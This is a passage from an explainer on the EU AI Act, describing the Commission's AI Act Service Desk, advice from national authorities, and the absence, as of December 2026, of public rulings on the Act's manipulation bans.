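The AI Act Service Desk, which the Commission opened in October 2025, answers companies' questions about the Act. It is useful for fairly general questions, such as whether a start-up that adapts someone else's model counts as a provider. It is less useful for judging whether a particular chatbot is likely to cause significant harm, because that depends on the chatbot's design, its users and test results that the company may not want to send to a help desk. The desk's answers don't bind authorities or courts.

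National authorities can also advise companies, especially small ones. Their advice is most useful to a start-up they would supervise. If the AI Office supervises a chatbot, the national authority advising its developer would not decide the case. Even when the advice comes from the supervising authority, a court can later disagree with it.

As of early December 2026, none of these three channels appears to have produced a public ruling on whether a particular product breaches either manipulation ban. On 18 November, the member states' representatives on the AI Board met and compared their experience with sandboxes and prohibited practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the meeting without mentioning any such ruling. On 16 November, the Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside experts and interested organisations, discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its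 future advice.
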